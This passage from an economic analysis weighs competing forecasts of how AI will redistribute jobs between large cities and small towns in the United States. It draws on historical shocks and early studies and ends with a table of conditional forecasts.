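Other researchers expect smaller cities to be hit harder. Nokia's *Yes, AI will reshape American cities, but not equally* describes a study that matched more than 24,700 AI patents with nearly 18,000 work tasks. Many of the places most at risk were midsize cities that depended on a single sector. The patents date from 2015 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT, and cover many kinds of AI besides language models. The ranking may therefore be out of date, but the warning about single-sector cities is credible because the China shock also did the most lasting damage in areas with a narrow range of industries.

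The economists Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy used the Rust Belt's experience to forecast the effects of language models. They expect AI to affect nearly 20 percent of the workforce, mostly in educated coastal regions, according to Rochester Beacon's *Rochester and the looming disruption of artificial intelligence* (2025). *How A.I. Could Reshape the Economic Geography of America* (Jayakumar, 2024) cites their paper alongside a forecast that some once-struggling midsize cities in the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South may benefit. Lower costs could attract employers to these cities, but the China shock gives little reason to expect many people to move there, since workers in exposed areas became less likely to take jobs elsewhere.

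### Why large cities might gain most

Richard Florida, the urban researcher who coined the term "creative class", expects AI to make big cities more important. He divides work into manual work, cognitive work and work that depends on social skills (Gioino, 2026, *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*). He argues that AI makes social skills more valuable by automating the other two kinds of work, and that these skills cluster in big cities. For example, if a bank can produce an analysis in minutes, it can pitch to more clients and may need more people who are good at winning their trust, and those people benefit from being near the clients.

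Michaels's findings on highways and the better recovery of educated areas from Chinese imports both fit this view. Some early evidence also suggests that AI helps the industries most exposed to it. Makridis, of Arizona State University, reports that in 2024, industries whose AI exposure was one standard deviation higher had gained 10 percent in productivity, 3.9 percent in jobs and 4.8 percent in wages relative to comparable industries in the same state. But the study compares industries, so it cannot show that New York gained on Kokomo. The productivity gains also began in 2021, when technology firms were hiring heavily for other reasons.

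Creative jobs are a harder test of Florida's theory. By Gioino's figures, film and sound recording, broadcasting and streaming, and publishing together lost about 189,000 American jobs, mostly between 2022 and 2026. Performing arts and spectator sports, which bring people together in one place, added about 67,000. The contrast fits the theory, but live events were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, and strikes contributed to the film losses in 2023. Even if the theory is right, workers in shrinking fields, such as film editors in Los Angeles, cannot easily move into growing ones, such as concert promotion.

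Goff, in *Cities sell knowledge AI sells it*, makes the opposite forecast. Cities have long been productive partly because workers learn from people nearby, and AI can now supply much of that knowledge anywhere. He cites a study of about 5,000 customer support agents in which an AI tool raised productivity by 14 percent overall and by 34 percent among novices, apparently by passing on what experienced agents knew. If novices in small towns can learn this way, they have less reason to start their careers in a big city.

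Goff also makes a testable prediction. In his model, a city's economic output per person rises with its population raised to a power, typically between 0.05 and 0.10. He expects that power to fall by at least 0.01 between 2025 and 2035. If it falls from 0.08 to 0.07, a city with ten times the population of another will go from 20 percent richer per person to 17 percent. So even if he is right, big cities could keep most of their advantage. He concedes that AI might instead concentrate activity, and that the result will depend on how researchers draw city boundaries.

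Remote work is the closest recent parallel, since it also let people do office jobs far from the office. *Spatial Implications of Telecommuting* simulates a lasting increase in remote work across 4,502 American locations. In the model, talent and spending power spread out somewhat from the leading cities, and workers who can do their jobs remotely gain at the expense of those who can't. These results support a modest version of Goff's forecast, but remote workers kept their jobs and took their pay with them, which workers replaced by AI cannot do.

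Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same map of AI exposure. Digital Planet treats high exposure as a risk of job loss, while *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* treats low exposure as a disadvantage. The Beijing paper describes the less exposed outskirts as a "spatial poverty trap", where workers have little contact with AI and little help improving their skills. Exposure scores cannot show which interpretation is right.

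Large cities will probably keep their lead in total jobs and income, because they still have the skills and employers that helped educated areas recover from earlier shocks. But even if these cities keep growing, young graduates there may lose their route into office careers.

### Whether small places lose most in the end

A town can escape the first job losses and still fall behind. In Work Shift's *Winners and losers on AI*, Mark Muro of Brookings warns that places with little AI should not be relieved. AEI argues that slow adoption could reinforce the rural "brain drain", as the most skilled students and workers keep leaving for metropolitan areas.

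The best-developed version of this forecast predates generative AI. McKinsey Global Institute's *The future of work in America* projected that 25 large cities and their outer suburbs, which had 44 percent of the population, would account for about 60 percent of net job growth through 2030. It also projected that, over a decade, employment would grow by 1 percent in more than 1,100 rural counties and shrink by 3 percent in roughly 970 poorer ones.

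The projected job losses are out of date because they were based on the assumption that automation would hit food service and factory work hard. Of the 512 counties where automation was projected to displace more than a quarter of workers, 429 were rural. But the projection that growth would concentrate in a few cities matches an existing trend. The same 25 cities and their suburbs had accounted for more than two-thirds of job growth in the previous decade, so if small towns keep falling behind, that alone will not show that AI was the cause.

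The historical evidence mostly supports the pessimists. Remote counties gained little or nothing from interstates, Iowa's smallest towns lost the most trade, and the British villages that lost their trains still had fewer people decades later. Manning and colleagues also cite research finding that workers lose less when they change jobs in densely populated places. A clerk in a small town has fewer employers to apply to than one in a city, and may have to move.

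AI would help small towns most with services they could not otherwise afford, and less with winning new business from outside. John Tamny argues in RealClearMarkets that the smallest towns will gain most, because AI can do the work of the talented young people who left. He gives the example of a rural hospital that survives because AI makes its administration cheaper. That could happen, and keeping the hospital open would be worth far more to the town than a few clerical jobs. But a rural business that sells to outside customers gets no lasting advantage from a tool its city competitors can buy at the same price.

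### Regional harm and national gain

To support his forecast of national gains and local harm, Hicks writes that the United States lost 7.9 million factory jobs and gained 68.4 million jobs between 1979 and 2009. The second figure seems too high, since total payroll employment rose by only about 40 million over those years. His main point still holds with the lower figure, though part of the job growth came from a larger population.

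The China shock is the strongest evidence for this forecast. But the industries most exposed to Chinese imports were small and concentrated in particular areas, while the work that AI can do is spread much more widely. In Digital Planet's projections, the worst-hit jurisdiction loses 11.3 percent of its jobs, less than twice the national average of about 6 percent. Half of the projected losses come from 26 occupations, but every state has programmers and office staff.

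If AI causes large job losses, they may be spread across most cities rather than ruining a few regions, and the deepest local damage may be in towns that depend on one office employer. Spreading the losses would make them easier for each metro area to absorb but harder for workers to escape by moving.

Americans were also moving less even before AI arrived. McKinsey reports that 6.1 percent moved between counties or states in 1990 and 3.6 percent in 2017. Truth on the Market's *AI's labor impact will emerge from the institutions that govern its use* (2025) argues that this decline left the affected communities with more of the burden of import competition. It blames housing constraints and labor-market rigidities, so making it easier to build homes in growing cities could reduce the harm from AI as well. That would help only if those cities were still hiring people who had lost their jobs.

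### Where the comparison breaks down

People can fight a highway or a big-box store because it has to be built in a particular place. Cordell persuaded Oklahoma to drop its bypass, and dozens of counties kept Walmart out. A town council can't keep AI out, because local employers and residents can buy it online and a head office in another state can use it to replace the town's call center. Voters can stop a data center, but that doesn't protect nearby office jobs from AI. AI is also available in every town, so researchers have no untouched towns for comparison.

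AI could also affect jobs much faster. Britain closed its railways over three decades, and American factories lost work to China over about two decades, while Digital Planet's projection covers two to five years. If 3 percent of an employer's staff retire each year, it can cut about 14 percent of its jobs in five years without dismissing anyone. Retirements at that rate would cover the losses projected for most cities, but a call center that replaces half its staff in two years has to lay people off. These losses could still be delayed if employers are slow to reorganize.

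Another difference is that AI keeps improving. A bypass diverts a town's through traffic once, and China's share of American manufacturing imports stopped growing around 2010, so economists could then study how places recovered. A worker who retrains for a safer office job may find a few years later that AI can do that one too. Digital Planet identifies 33 occupations, with 4.9 million workers, where job losses could swing from under 10 percent to over 40 percent within two to five years. Small errors in forecasting AI's abilities or adoption could therefore cause large errors in forecasting a town's job losses.

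The most serious difference is that new work may not appear. After factories closed, people found jobs in clinics, schools and restaurants because machines could not do that work. If AI and robots can do much of the new work too, the usual recovery may be weak or absent. Hicks thinks this is unlikely, because cheaper goods and services leave people with money to spend on other things. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that even if the country gains as many jobs as it loses, the new ones may come years later and in other regions, and may require qualifications that displaced workers lack. The historical cases support that warning, but they cannot show whether enough new jobs will come, because none of them involved a technology that might also do the replacement jobs.

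### Conditional forecasts

The forecasts in this table are inferences from the historical cases and the early evidence on AI. No study has tested them. Each percentage is a rough judgment of how likely the outcome is if the condition holds, not how likely the condition is.

| If | Then | Confidence | Indicator to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers use AI mainly to hire fewer young graduates | Knowledge cities have the largest shortfall in entry-level jobs, but most still have more jobs in 2031 than in 2026 | 65% | New hires by age and metro area |
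| AI can handle most customer calls and claims without staff | The largest percentage losses occur in small call-center and back-office towns, not in big cities | 75% | Layoff notices and unemployment claims by town |
| Residents buy tax, legal and teaching services from distant AI suppliers | Local practices shrink in most towns, but few towns lose more than 2% of their jobs this way | 70% | Share of residents' tax returns signed by local preparers |
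| AI creates new work that mostly needs graduates | Large cities recover sooner than small towns that lost the same share of jobs | 70% | Employment rate at ages 25 to 54, five years after the losses |
| AI reduces demand for most office occupations at once | Laid-off office workers who move to another city do little better than those who stay | 55% | Earnings of movers and stayers in linked payroll records |

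The forecast for knowledge cities depends on hiring, so unemployment figures would be a poor test. Total employment is a useful second check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment up in 6 large metropolitan areas, down in 1* covers the year to September 2026 and shows no sign of a general collapse in big cities. The forecast would be wrong if San Jose, Seattle and Washington all lost jobs for several years while less exposed cities grew.

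The forecast for call-center towns deserves the most confidence because it depends mostly on arithmetic. If the call center in the earlier example cut half its staff, the town would lose a tenth of its jobs. The main uncertainty is whether employers would make such cuts quickly or just stop replacing people who leave. Call centers often have high turnover, so even a rapid decline might produce few layoff notices.

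The 2 percent limit on losses from distant services also follows partly from arithmetic. If private tax, legal and tutoring practices provide 4 percent of a town's jobs and lose a third of them, the town loses 1.3 percent of its jobs directly, and about 2 percent if each job lost eliminates another half a job locally. The money residents save on these services would offset some of this. The estimate would be too low if AI also replaced many public school teachers or medical staff, who make up a much larger share of local employment.

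The forecast that large cities will recover sooner relies on evidence from the China shock, in which graduates took nearly all the net new jobs. It would fail if Goff is right that AI removes much of the benefit of working near other skilled people. His measure, the relationship between a city's size and its output per person, would help show whether he is right, though not for several years.

Manning and colleagues warn that evidence from isolated layoffs may not apply when related occupations shrink together, so the forecast about moving is close to 50 percent. People who can afford to move tend to have more savings and better contacts, so some would do better even if moving itself didn't help. Researchers would need to compare them with similar people who stayed, or they could mistake the effect of those advantages for a benefit of moving.
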